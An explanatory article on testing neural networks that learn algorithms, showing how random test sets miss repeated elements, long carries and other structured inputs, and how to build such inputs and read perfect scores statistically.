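# Testing learned algorithms on repeated elements and other structured inputs

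## What a test of a learned algorithm has to show

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a task such as sorting a list, copying a string or adding two numbers. Programmers usually write algorithms by hand, but a neural network can also learn one from examples. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training changes the weights gradually until the function's outputs match the correct answers on a set of examples. The weights then encode the procedure in a form that people cannot read directly, so most of what people know about it comes from giving the network inputs and checking its outputs.

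Testing on random lists can be misleading. A network trained to sort may sort a million random lists correctly and still fail on a short list in which one number occurs twice. Explaining how this happens requires an exact definition of "correctly".

A specification is the rule that fixes the correct output for every allowed input. Frade's *Insertion Sort*, a set of course slides on program verification, gives the usual specification for sorting, which requires the output to be sorted and to be a permutation of the input. A permutation holds the same elements, each the same number of times. For the input [3, 1, 3, 2], the correct output is [1, 2, 3, 3]. The list [1, 2, 3] is sorted but is not a permutation of the input, because it has lost a 3. A specification also has to state which inputs are allowed. "Sort any list of whole numbers" and "sort any list of different whole numbers" are different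 specifications, and a procedure can meet the second while breaking the first. A general algorithm meets the specification on every allowed input, not only on common ones.

There are usually far too many allowed inputs to test them all. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of factors, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but its owners want every one to be right because they do not know in advance which will come up. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only test a sample of the inputs, which can miss whole classes of critical cases.

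György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, draw the same contrast in the terms of machine learning. For a task with one correct answer per input, it comes down to two quantities. Let e(x) be 1 if the model's output on input x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let μ(x) be the probability that x turns up in the test. Then

average error = the sum over all x of μ(x) · e(x)

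worst-case error = the largest e(x) over all allowed x

A test set estimates a model's average error. The worst-case error is 0 if the model is correct on every input and 1 otherwise, so a model that fails on one list in a billion has an average error of 0.000000001 and a worst-case error of 1. György and colleagues call reaching a worst-case error of 0 "exact learning". They show that it amounts to doing well under every possible distribution of inputs, so good results under a few chosen distributions do not imply it.

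### A rule that sorts every list of distinct numbers

The next-larger-value rule first writes the smallest input value. It then repeatedly writes the smallest input value greater than the last one written, and stops when no greater value remains. The table traces the rule on a list without repeats and on a list with one repeat.

| Last value written | Greater values in [3, 1, 4, 2] | Next output | Greater values in [3, 1, 3, 2] | Next output |
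|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 1 | 3, 1, 3, 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3, 4, 2 | 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | none | stop |
| 4 | none | stop | | |

The rule outputs [1, 2, 3, 4] for the first list, which is correct, but [1, 2, 3] for the second. After writing one 3, the rule skips the other, which is not greater than the last value written. It writes each value only once, however many times the value occurs in the input, so it fails on every list with a repeat.

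This rule correctly sorts every list without repeats. Let the numbers in the list be s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ. The rule outputs s₁ first. After outputting sᵢ, it outputs the smallest input value greater than sᵢ, which is sᵢ₊₁, and it stops after sₙ because no greater value remains. A tester would therefore measure 100% accuracy on any number of such lists, even all of them. The tester needs a list with a repeat to distinguish the rule from sorting, and one such list is enough.

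Qi and Zhong found this rule inside a small network trained on distinct numbers. They pointed out that it fails on duplicates because the next value may equal the one before it.

Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, give a general definition that applies here, though they had image classifiers in mind. If f is the true rule, a "false structure" is, roughly, a different rule g that agrees with f on all the training inputs but disagrees with it somewhere else. Let C be the set of inputs on which f and g disagree. The probability of C indicates how much harm it does to learn g instead of f. Here f is sorting, g is the next-larger-value rule, and C is the set of all lists with a repeat. C has probability zero if the tester draws numbers without replacement. If the tester draws each number independently, the probability of C can be anywhere from very low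 to almost one, depending on the length of the lists and the number of possible values.

### How a transformer writes a sorted list

Most of these networks are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. It now underlies essentially all large language models (see the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

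A transformer works on tokens, the units into which a text is cut. In a sorting task, each number can be one token, with a separator token to mark the end of the input. The network turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and usually adds a second vector, the positional encoding, that depends on the token's position in the sequence. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. The network uses the vector at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine the next output token. That token is added to the end of the sequence and the computation runs again, so each output token depends on the input and all the output before it.

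The layers move information between positions by attention. At each position the network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector ("value" here has nothing to do with the numbers in the list). The score between position i and position j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

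weight of j for i = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) / the sum over all m of exp(scoreᵢₘ)

The result at position i is the average of the value vectors, using these weights. In a model that generates text, this average includes only position i and earlier positions. After attention, each layer applies a small feed-forward network to every position separately.

A single attention layer is enough to implement the next-larger-value rule. Suppose the last token written is a 2, which supplies the query. If training has set the weights so that numbers above 2 get high scores, with the smallest scoring highest, nearly all the attention falls on the 3 in the input and the next output is 3.

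Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) observe in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* that a single attention layer without positional encodings cannot sort lists with duplicates, because the model has to keep track of how many copies to output. Suppose a model is sorting [3, 3, 3, 5] and has written one 3. The sequence so far holds four 3s, one 5 and the separator, and the correct next token is 3. If the model is instead sorting [3, 3, 5] and has written two 3s, the sequence holds the same tokens, but the correct next token is 5. The last token is 3 in both cases, so the query is the same, and the weighted average runs over the same collection of tokens. The layer therefore produces the same output in both cases, and one of them must be wrong. Positional encodings can distinguish the two cases because they give copies of 3 at different positions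 different vectors.

### Shortcuts, structured inputs and seeds

Whether training pushes a network beyond the simple rule depends on the examples. The training distribution is the random process that produces the training inputs, and the test distribution is the one that produces the test inputs. In most of machine learning the two are the same. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains what goes wrong in that case. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify these pictures by at least three rules, using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures from the same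 source, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When they moved the shapes to other places, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had used location.

A shortcut is a procedure that gives correct outputs on the training distribution because of some regularity there, and wrong outputs where that regularity is absent. The regularity was location in the star pictures, and in the sorting example it is that all the numbers differ. Whether a procedure counts as a shortcut also depends on the specification. If the specification covers only distinct numbers, the next-larger-value rule is a general algorithm.

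A test can expose a shortcut by deliberately removing the regularity it relies on. A structured input is built to have a chosen property, such as many equal elements, that random sampling seldom produces. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) uses "structured" in this sense for additions in which a carry passes through many digits. The networks it tested, whose design predates the transformer, got more than 99% of uniformly random additions right on numbers much longer than any in training, but failed on a much larger share of the structured ones.

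Two networks with the same design and training data can also learn different procedures. A seed is the number that fixes a network's random starting weights or the order of its training data. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 copies of a two-layer transformer to sort 16 distinct integers between 1 and 128, changing only the starting weights. In 26% of the copies, the learned procedure depended on both attention layers, while in the rest, removing the second layer did no damage. Both kinds sorted random lists perfectly, but the kind that needed only one attention layer could not sort lists of consecutive integers, such as a shuffled 41 to 56. A test result therefore applies only to the network tested, and conclusions about a design or training method require testing networks trained from several seeds.

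### Where a method fails, and which method it is

Algorithmic tasks suit this kind of testing unusually well. As Price and colleagues put it, simple algorithms have a well-defined output for all conceivable inputs, and a few lines of ordinary code can compute it, so nobody has to label anything. The tester can also quickly generate whatever inputs the test needs, such as ten thousand lists with exactly five 3s in them. Photographs offer neither advantage. It is very hard to write down what makes a picture a picture of a cow, and Geirhos and colleagues say that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise.

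One counterexample, an allowed input on which the output breaks the specification, is enough to refute a claim that a model has learned a general algorithm, because the specification covers every allowed input. It does not refute a weaker claim such as "This model sorts 99.9% of lists drawn in such and such a way", which can be true despite any number of counterexamples and is enough for some uses. György and colleagues reply that algorithms are meant for general use, so a distribution that reflects their future use is often not available. That seems right for a general-purpose model, but much less so for a network with one narrow job and a known stream of inputs.

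Dijkstra observed that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none, and the same is true of learned algorithms. For example, a procedure that correctly counts only up to five copies of a number will pass every test in which no number occurs more than five times.

A failure alone is also not enough to identify the procedure the network uses. Suppose a model turns [3, 1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. It may be following the next-larger-value rule, or it may be sorting correctly and stopping one token too soon. The input [1, 1, 2] distinguishes these, because the next-larger-value rule gives [1, 2] and stopping too soon gives [1, 1]. But the model may also be sorting correctly and then deleting duplicates. That procedure gives the same output as the next-larger-value rule on every list, so no test of inputs and outputs could tell the two apart.

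Settling the matter requires looking inside the model. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, do this for small transformers. They translate the weights into a program in a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, then remove as much of the program as they can without changing the predictions much. They often recovered short, readable programs from models that stayed correct on inputs longer than any in training. The method failed to extract such programs from models that did not, which are the ones a researcher looking for shortcuts most wants to read. They also accept a program as faithful if it matches the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. The program and model can still differ on rare inputs, so even a readable program needs testing against the model on structured inputs.

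The tester first estimates which kinds of input will appear too rarely in a random test set to affect the score. The tester then builds inputs of those kinds, controlling the amount of repetition, and scores the model's answers on them. If the scores drop, the tester has to find the cause, since a shortcut is only one of several possibilities. Next, the tester searches for failing inputs that nobody thought to build. Once someone has retrained or redesigned the model, the tester must repeat the tests on both old and new inputs, because the repaired model may have learned only the cases that exposed the problem.

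## Calculating what uniform random test inputs miss

A tester can calculate how often a random test set will contain a given kind of input before running the model at all. Take lists of n values, each drawn independently and with equal probability from N possible values. The first draw cannot repeat anything. If the first i draws all differ, they have used up i of the N values, so the next draw differs from all of them with probability 1 − i/N. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that no value occurs twice, and therefore

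P(at least one repeat) = 1 − (1 − 0/N) · (1 − 1/N) · (1 − 2/N) · … · (1 − (n − 1)/N)

Ten values drawn uniformly at random from 100 are all different with probability 0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.91, or about 0.63, so about 37% of such lists contain a repeat. If the values are drawn from a million instead, only about 1 list in 22,000 does. When N is large, the probability of a repeat among n draws from N values is approximately n(n − 1)/(2N), because the draws form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and each pair matches with probability 1/N.

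The next-larger-value rule fails on every list with a repeat, so a random test will catch it only if at least one test list has a repeat. In 10,000 lists over 100 values, the rule would fail about 3,700 times. In 10,000 lists over a million values, the expected number of lists with a repeat is 0.45, and there is a 64% chance that there are none and the rule scores 100%.

Heavy repetition is much rarer in random strings than a single repeat. Among strings of ten random digits, 99.96% contain some digit at least twice, but only about 1 in 217,000 has exactly two distinct digits, as 7377337737 does. There are 45 ways to choose the two digits. Each of the ten places can hold either one, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings, less the two that use only one digit. That makes 45 × 1,022 = 45,990 strings out of 10¹⁰. A test set of 10,000 random strings has a 4.5% chance of containing at least one such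 string.

A similar calculation bounds the chance of drawing many copies of one value. The chance that k particular draws from N values all agree is 1/Nᵏ⁻¹, so the chance that some value occurs at least k times in n draws is at most the number of ways to choose k of the n draws, divided by Nᵏ⁻¹. For ten draws from 100 values, the bound is 1.2% for three copies, 1 in 400,000 for five and 1 in 48 million for six. A procedure that counts correctly only up to five copies would pass any random test of this kind that a tester is likely to run.

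### What a perfect score proves

If a model's true failure rate is f and the tests are independent, the model passes all n tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least one test more than 95% of the time. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the limit is 0.03%.

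Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, points out that detecting no events does not show that a treatment never causes the effect. By the same rule, a tester needs to draw about 3/p inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of a kind that occurs with probability p. For the strings with two distinct digits, that is about 650,000 inputs.

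The rule of three bounds only the failure rate f averaged over the distribution that the tester sampled. In the example with a million values, a tester who saw 10,000 passes would conclude that the model fails on fewer than 0.03% of lists. The conclusion is true, since the next-larger-value rule fails on 0.0045% of lists, but the rule fails on every list with a repeat.

Testers can see such a gap if they report results separately for each stratum, a group of test inputs that share a property. Here the property is the number of copies of the most frequent value. The table shows what a tester can expect from 10,000 random lists of ten values between 1 and 100, and what the tester can conclude if the model sorts them all correctly.

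| Copies of the most frequent value | Expected number of lists | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,282 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 3,605 | 0.08% |
| 3 | 112 | 2.7% |
| 4 or more | 2 | 78% |
| All lists together | 10,000 | 0.03% |

The test has shown almost nothing about lists with four or more equal values, even though the bottom line looks like strong evidence. It included only two such lists, so the 3/n approximation is too inaccurate, and the 78% limit comes from solving (1 − f)² = 0.05 directly. A tester would need about 50 million random lists to lower that limit to 0.03%, but only 10,000 if they built lists of this kind directly.

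Drug safety staff split their data in the same way. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule of three applies within subgroups such as age bands. Using several strata requires a correction, because each 95% limit has a 5% chance of being wrong. With four strata, the chance that at least one limit is wrong can reach 20%. The constant 3 applies only to 95% confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula for other levels. Using 4.4/n instead of 3/n in each of the four strata keeps the overall risk at 5%.

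### Long carries and the Neural GPU

The best-known case of a random test hiding a failure involves the Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). The network writes its input into a grid of vectors and applies the same small local operation to the whole grid once for every input symbol, so longer inputs get more steps of computation. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, the best networks added and multiplied numbers of up to 2,000 bits without an error on any input tested. Each result came from a search over 729 training runs, of which usually only a few worked at 2,000 bits.

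A year later, Price and colleagues tested the same kind of network on additions with long carries. In binary addition, a carry that arrives at a column moves on to the next if the column's two digits are a 0 and a 1. Two 0s absorb the carry, and two 1s produce a new one whether or not a carry arrives. Two random digits are a 0 and a 1 half the time, so a carry passes through k columns with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for k = 20.

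A carry can start in many columns of an addition, which somewhat raises the chance of a long one. In a random 100-bit addition, about 80 columns leave room for a carry to pass through 20 more, and a carry starts in each with probability 1/4, so roughly 1 addition in 52,000 contains such a carry. Even at 2,000 bits, only about 1 in 2,100 does, so tests on very long random numbers provided little evidence about long carries.

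The networks solved more than 99% of long random additions, even though a single wrong digit in a 100-digit answer counted as a failure. But they typically failed when a carry ran for more than 20 steps in binary addition. In decimal addition, most of them stopped working reliably after six steps. A decimal carry moves on only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, and six such steps are about as improbable as 20 in binary. This suggests the networks learned to carry only as far as their training examples regularly required.

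Price and colleagues then added examples with long carries to the training data. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could be longer than 20 steps. The retrained network usually handled carries of 20 steps but not of 30. The rarity of long carries was therefore only part of the problem, because training on many carries of up to 20 steps did not teach the network to handle longer ones.

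The failure also varied between networks. Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition model from 1,121 seeds and recorded the carry length at which each model began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the models, this was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5% reached at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding a model that could carry through 1,000 digits would take 200 million training runs.

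Random tests could hardly have distinguished these two groups. Only about 1 random 100-digit addition in 240,000 contains a carry through seven or more columns, and only about 1 in 250 million contains a carry through ten or more. A developer choosing among the 1,121 models by their score on random additions would have had almost no basis for the choice.

Multiplication models had the same weakness with carries, and they also failed on some numbers with many leading zeros. A model with an error rate below 1% on random 100-digit numbers correctly computed 2 × 2, but when both numbers had 99 zeros in front of the 2, its output had a block of stray digits in the middle of the zeros. One trained model failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single-digit numbers padded in this way. A random 100-digit string starts with 99 zeros with probability 10⁻⁹⁹, so a random test would practically never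 include one.

The padded numbers that failed differed from seed to seed, and averaging the outputs of several models could remove those errors. But all the models consistently failed on long carries.

### Flip-flop strings

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, found such a gap in a task simpler than addition, which requires remembering only a single bit. A flip-flop string consists of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" (w) stores its bit, "ignore" (i) has no effect, and "read" (r) must be followed by the bit stored last. After w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 i 1 r, the correct next symbol is 0.

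The strings had 256 instructions. In training, 80% were ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. Liu and colleagues built two more test distributions with strings of the same length, each containing many cases of a kind that is very rare in training. In sparse strings, 98% of the instructions are ignores, so the last write is often far away. In dense strings, only 10% are ignores, and the model has to pick the latest of many writes.

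If each instruction is a write with probability p, the last write is more than d instructions back with probability (1 − p)ᵈ. For d = 100, this is 0.003% in the training distribution and 37% in sparse strings. The formula doesn't apply to reads near the start of a string, where the opening write is at most d instructions back.

Nearly all the transformers made no errors on a test set of 26,508 reads from the training distribution. The rule of three would put their failure rate below about 0.011%, although this bound is rough because reads in the same string are not independent. On the sparse and dense strings, they made scattered errors, whose number varied widely between seeds and even between moments in the same training run, while accuracy on ordinary strings stayed flat. Liu and colleagues trained more than 10,000 transformers of different sizes and settings. Some changes cut the errors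 by a factor of ten or more, but nothing eliminated them reliably. Including sparse and dense strings in the training data helped most, but even then only 6 of 25 runs finished with no detected error.

An LSTM, an older recurrent design that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, did much better. A one-layer LSTM with less than a hundredth of the transformer's parameters made no errors on the rare strings in any of 100 runs, so the task can be learned from the ordinary training strings. Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can also represent a correct solution, so the transformers' errors come from the solutions that training finds rather than from a limit of the design.

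Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Position Encoding*, use a simplified attention layer to explain why distance causes trouble. To find the latest write, the layer must score writes above ignores by some amount Δ. It must also score later tokens above earlier ones, by at least some amount δ per step, to distinguish the latest write from older ones. A write i steps back then scores at most Δ − iδ above an ignore at the current position, so once i exceeds Δ/δ, the ignore gets more weight. A smaller δ extends the layer's reach but shrinks the latest write's advantage over the one before it, which matters in dense strings. Liu and colleagues saw such a trade-off when longer training reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones.

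Researchers have since used the flip-flop task to test new designs. Rotary encoding (RoPE), the usual positional encoding in large language models, depends only on the distance between two tokens. Golovneva and colleagues replaced it with an encoding that can count chosen tokens, such as writes, instead of all tokens. *PaTH Attention* (2025) introduced an encoding that depends on the content of all the tokens between the two. The table gives the error rates.

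| Source and network | Training distribution | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golovneva and colleagues, four layers, rotary | 1.8% | 20.3% | not reported |
| Golovneva and colleagues, four layers, new encoding | 0.0% | 4.9% | not reported |
| *PaTH Attention*, one layer, rotary | 6.9% | 40.3% | 0.01% |
| *PaTH Attention*, one layer, new encoding | 0% | 0.0001% | 0% |

These networks are smaller than the main one that Liu and colleagues used, and the rotary versions make errors even on ordinary strings, so rows from different sources are not comparable. But within each source, the designs differ far more clearly in the sparse column than on the training distribution. The new encoding in *PaTH Attention* nearly solves the task, with an error rate of 0.0001%.

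Theory gives some reason to expect ordinary transformers to make errors on flip-flop strings longer than those in training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) connects transformers' success on longer inputs with whether a program in C-RASP, a small language built around counting, can solve the task. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) reports a proof that no program in a version of C-RASP recognises the flip-flop language. This does not directly explain errors on sparse strings of the same length as those in training.

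Passing the flip-flop test also guarantees little about performance on similar tasks. Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, trained small Mamba-2 networks, which like an LSTM carry a fixed-size state from token to token. They scored 100% on ordinary flip-flop strings. Zhou then added an "undo" instruction that cancels the most recent write still in force and restores the previous bit. A two-layer network scored 98.55% on random strings that included undos, but 41.10%, worse than guessing, on strings with eleven writes followed by ten undos. These strings were no longer than the ones in training, so length cannot be the cause. Undos made up only 5% of the training instructions, so the probability of ten in a row starting at any given place was 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

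Zhou concludes that the network flips the current bit at an undo instead of recovering the earlier one. Flipping is correct whenever the last two stored bits differ. The direct evidence for this is partial. In 38% of the strings the network got right, its answer still depended on bits that an undo had removed.

### Whether rare inputs matter in use

If an input occurs once in ten trillion cases, a user may reasonably not care what the model does with it. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) considers a similar argument, that failures outside the training distribution may not matter in practice if there is enough training data with step-by-step supervision. This is plainly right for some failures, such as getting 2 times 2 wrong when each 2 is written with 99 zeros in front, because nobody needs to do that calculation.

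The probabilities in this section assume uniform sampling, but the inputs that people give to a deployed model are not uniform. A web server's log repeats the status code for "success" on line after line. A column in a table may hold only "yes" and "no", and a thermometer that reports every second will give the same reading for minutes. Program code constantly reuses a few variable names and also overwrites their values. Yuxuan Liu observes in *First Passage Attention* (2026) that assigning a new value to a variable makes the old one obsolete, which is what a write does in a flip-flop string. Long carries also occur in everyday data, such as when a counter passes 999,999.

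Uniform sampling is the worst choice for finding repeats. If value v has probability p(v), two independent draws match with probability equal to the sum of p(v)² over all values. With N possible values, this sum reaches its minimum of 1/N only when all values are equally likely. For example, if one of 100 values accounts for half of all entries and the other 99 share the rest equally, two entries match about 25% of the time, compared with 1% under uniform sampling.

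A model that sorts correctly unless some value occurs three or more times would score 98.9% on uniform random lists of ten values drawn from 100. In the stream where one value accounts for half of the entries, that value occurs three or more times in 94.5% of lists, so the model would score at most 5.5%.

Even a small failure rate makes an error likely when a computation repeats the same operation enough times. Liu and colleagues therefore count any score below 100% on the flip-flop task as a failure. A model that misreads one bit in 10,000 has a 63% chance of at least one error in a computation with 10,000 reads.

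If a model's owner has a record of its real inputs, they can draw test inputs from that record. The rule of three then applies to the failure rate that users will see, as long as the mix of inputs stays the same. Without such a record, results by stratum are more useful than a single score. The failure rate in any future use is the sum, over all strata, of each stratum's share of inputs times its failure rate. Someone who later learns how repetitive the real inputs are can recalculate the sum with the new shares without retesting the model, provided that inputs within a stratum are similar enough for its failure rate to carry over to the real inputs.

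## Constructing test inputs with controlled repetition

Programmers had trouble with repeated elements in ordinary sorting functions long before anyone trained a network to sort. In 1991, two researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories found that a sort expected to take a few minutes had been running for hours. The numbers in their array rose to the middle and then fell again. On such arrays, the C library's sorting function, qsort, made a number of comparisons that grew with the square of the length. In *Engineering a Sort Function*, their colleagues Bentley and McIlroy (1993) describe their search for a replacement. They found that Berkeley's 1983 version took quadratic time on arrays of random zeros and ones, and that every version in a dozen Unix libraries could easily be slowed to quadratic time.

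These functions use Quicksort, which picks one element, moves smaller elements to one side of it and larger ones to the other, and then sorts each side in the same way. This is fast when the two sides are about equal in size. But the Berkeley function scanned past elements equal to the chosen one. When all the elements were identical, the rest ended up on one side, so each pass put only one element in its final position. Sorting 100,000 identical elements this way takes about 5 billion comparisons, against about 1.7 million when every split is even.

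Bentley and McIlroy wrote their own function and a test program that builds arrays from five patterns, each with a parameter m. The table shows arrays of eight elements with m = 4 and positions i numbered from 0.

| Pattern | Element at position i | Example | What the array contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawtooth | remainder of i divided by m | 0 1 2 3 0 1 2 3 | a few values that recur at regular distances |
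| Random | random number from 0 to m − 1 | 2 0 3 3 1 0 2 3 | a few values in no order; m = 2 gives random zeros and ones |
| Stagger | remainder of i(m + 1) divided by the array's length | 0 5 2 7 4 1 6 3 | large regular jumps; no repeats unless m + 1 and the length share a factor |
| Plateau | i or m, whichever is smaller | 0 1 2 3 4 4 4 4 | a sorted stretch, then a long run of one value |
| Shuffle | next even number or, with probability 1/m, next odd number | 2 4 6 3 8 10 5 12 | two sorted lists mixed together, with no repeats |

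The program sorts each array in six forms. For the sawtooth, these are the original (0 1 2 3 0 1 2 3), the reverse (3 2 1 0 3 2 1 0), the original with its front half reversed (3 2 1 0 0 1 2 3), the original with its back half reversed (0 1 2 3 3 2 1 0), a sorted copy (0 0 1 1 2 2 3 3), and a "dithered" array. Dithering adds the remainder of i divided by 5 to each element, which gives 0 2 4 6 4 1 3 5 and turns many equal values into close ones. Reversing the back half of the sawtooth produces the same rise and fall that stalled qsort in 1991.

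The arrays have 100, 1,023, 1,024 or 1,025 elements, and m doubles from 1 until it reaches twice the length. With whole-number and floating-point versions of each array, there are 2,520 test sorts. The program reports any sort that uses more than 1.2 · n · log₂ n comparisons. It also checks each output against a trusted sort, which exposed several bugs.

Such patterns can matter in practice, even when they look artificial. *Re-engineering a qsort function (part 3)*, by raygard, describes how Berkeley programmers adopted the new function and in 1994 added a shortcut that switched to a simpler method, insertion sort, whenever a pass moved no elements. This brought back a slowdown that Bentley and McIlroy had reported for the old Berkeley function on a sawtooth with its front half reversed. In 2006 a developer of the PostgreSQL database traced a user's stalled sort to this shortcut, which had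 applied insertion sort to 736,357 elements. One version of the Berkeley system kept the shortcut until 2014.

A tester of neural networks can reuse the patterns but has to measure errors instead of speed. A standard transformer does the same amount of computation for every input of a given length, so repetition cannot slow down any step and can only make the output wrong. The tester also has to compare the whole output with the correct answer, because a network can drop or invent values. The Go Authors' *sort_test.go* (2009), the test file for the Go language's sorting functions, runs the same five patterns but checks only that the result is in order. That check is enough because those functions can only swap elements and so cannot lose one.

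### Lists of zeros and ones

Lists of zeros and ones are enough to test whether a comparison network sorts correctly. A comparison network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which takes two numbers and puts the smaller in the first place and the larger in the second. If a network sorts all 2ⁿ lists of n zeros and ones, it sorts every list of n numbers. This is the 0-1 principle, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth made well known. For ten numbers, a tester can run 1,024 lists instead of all 3,628,800 orderings.

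The proof, which Gerbessiotis (2004), in *Sorting Networks*, gives in full, rests on functions that never decrease. If x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y), then

min(f(x), f(y)) = f(min(x, y))

and the same holds for the maximum. It therefore makes no difference whether f is applied before a comparator or after it. By going through the comparators one at a time, we can extend this to the whole network: if the list a comes out as b, then f(a) comes out as f(b).

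Suppose a comparison network outputs some list in the wrong order, with a larger number u ahead of a smaller number v. Let f(x) be 0 if x ≤ v and 1 if x > v. If we apply f to each number in the original list and run the network on the result, it outputs a 1 (from u) ahead of a 0 (from v). So a comparison network that fails on some list also fails on a list of zeros and ones.

For example, suppose a faulty network for three numbers compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3, and stops. It turns [3, 2, 1] into [2, 3, 1] and then into [2, 1, 3], which is out of order. With v = 1, the function f turns the original input into [1, 1, 0], and the network turns that into [1, 0, 1], which is also out of order.

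Gerbessiotis notes that the principle applies only to procedures that make the same comparisons for every input and never inspect the values. A transformer meets neither condition. Its attention weights depend on the values, and it looks up a separate learned vector for each number, so nothing guarantees that it treats 41 and 42 the way it treats 0 and 1. It could also learn a procedure that works only for lists with at most two distinct values, such as writing the smallest value as often as it occurs and filling the remaining places with the largest. This procedure sorts every list of zeros and ones but turns [2, 1, 3] into [1, 3, 3].

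Two-valued lists are a good first test. Any such list with three or more elements contains a repeat, so the next-larger-value rule fails on all of them. Some also repeat one value very many times, which random lists almost never do. A tester can often run every two-valued list of a given length for one pair of values, since only 1,022 arrangements of ten elements use both values. The tester should repeat the test with several pairs, some close together and some far apart.

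### Lists with chosen repeats, gaps and ties

One way to build a list with exactly d distinct values is to choose d different values, put each in the list once, fill the remaining places with random choices from them, and shuffle. For eight elements and d = 3, this might give [47, 12, 80, 47, 47, 12, 80, 47]. Drawing every element independently would usually miss some values. For example, ten draws from eight values include about six of them on average.

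You can make one value appear exactly k times by putting k copies of it into the list, filling the other places with different values, and shuffling. With k = 4, a list of eight could be [30, 7, 30, 91, 30, 30, 52, 18].

In a list of eight, raising k, the number of copies of the repeated value, from 2 to 4 also reduces the number of distinct values from seven to five, so a drop in accuracy could come from either change. The tester can separate the two effects by comparing lists with the same number of distinct values but different multiplicities. For example, a list of eight can hold four distinct values with multiplicities 5, 1, 1 and 1 or with multiplicities 2, 2, 2 and 2.

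A tester can control the gap between values by shuffling a list of the form a, a + g, a + 2g and so on, where a is the starting value and g is the gap. With a = 41 and g = 1, a list of eight could be [44, 41, 47, 42, 48, 45, 43, 46]. Gatmiry and colleagues shuffled the numbers 41 to 56 in this way. The range of allowed values limits the gap. For example, 16 evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 128 can be at most 8 apart. A repeat is a gap of 0, so testing with gaps of 0, 1, 2 and so on can show whether a model has trouble only with equal values or also with close ones.

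Ties arise when the model sorts records instead of bare numbers. A record has a key, which determines the order, and other data. Two records with equal keys are tied, and the specification has to state whether they must keep their original order. A sort that preserves this order is called stable. Bentley and McIlroy did not require stability because the specification of qsort does not require it.

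The Go Authors test stability on 100,000 records with random keys from 0 to 999, so each key occurs about 100 times. The test labels each record with its original position, sorts by key, and checks that the labels still increase among records with the same key. The sorting function never compares the labels, but a language model is given the whole record. If the labels run in order, as in 3a 1b 3c 2d, a model that breaks ties alphabetically will seem to be stable. Random labels can expose this. For 3q 1f 3b 2m, the stable output is 1f 2m 3q 3b, but such a model puts 3b before 3q.

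### Strings that repeat themselves

In a copying task, both the number and the order of the repeats matter. A model can copy by context, matching the last few tokens it wrote to an earlier place in the input and writing the token that follows there. This fails when those few tokens occur in several places with different continuations. Two studies of copying in large language models generate strings with this ambiguity in different ways.

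Long runs are the simplest case. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a string from blocks of a single letter, choosing each block's letter at random from the 26 lowercase letters. After each letter, the block ends with a fixed switch probability p, so block lengths follow a geometric distribution: a block has length k with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · p, and the average length is 1/p. They cut the last block short when the string reaches the desired length. With p = 1/4, a string of 16 letters might be ccccchhkkkkkkqqq.

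When the switch probability p is 1, every block has one letter and the string is uniformly random. As p approaches 0, a single block fills the whole string, so all the letters are identical. The only difficulty in copying such a string is knowing when to stop. Guo and colleagues test both extremes and a middle condition with p = 1/101, where blocks average 101 letters.

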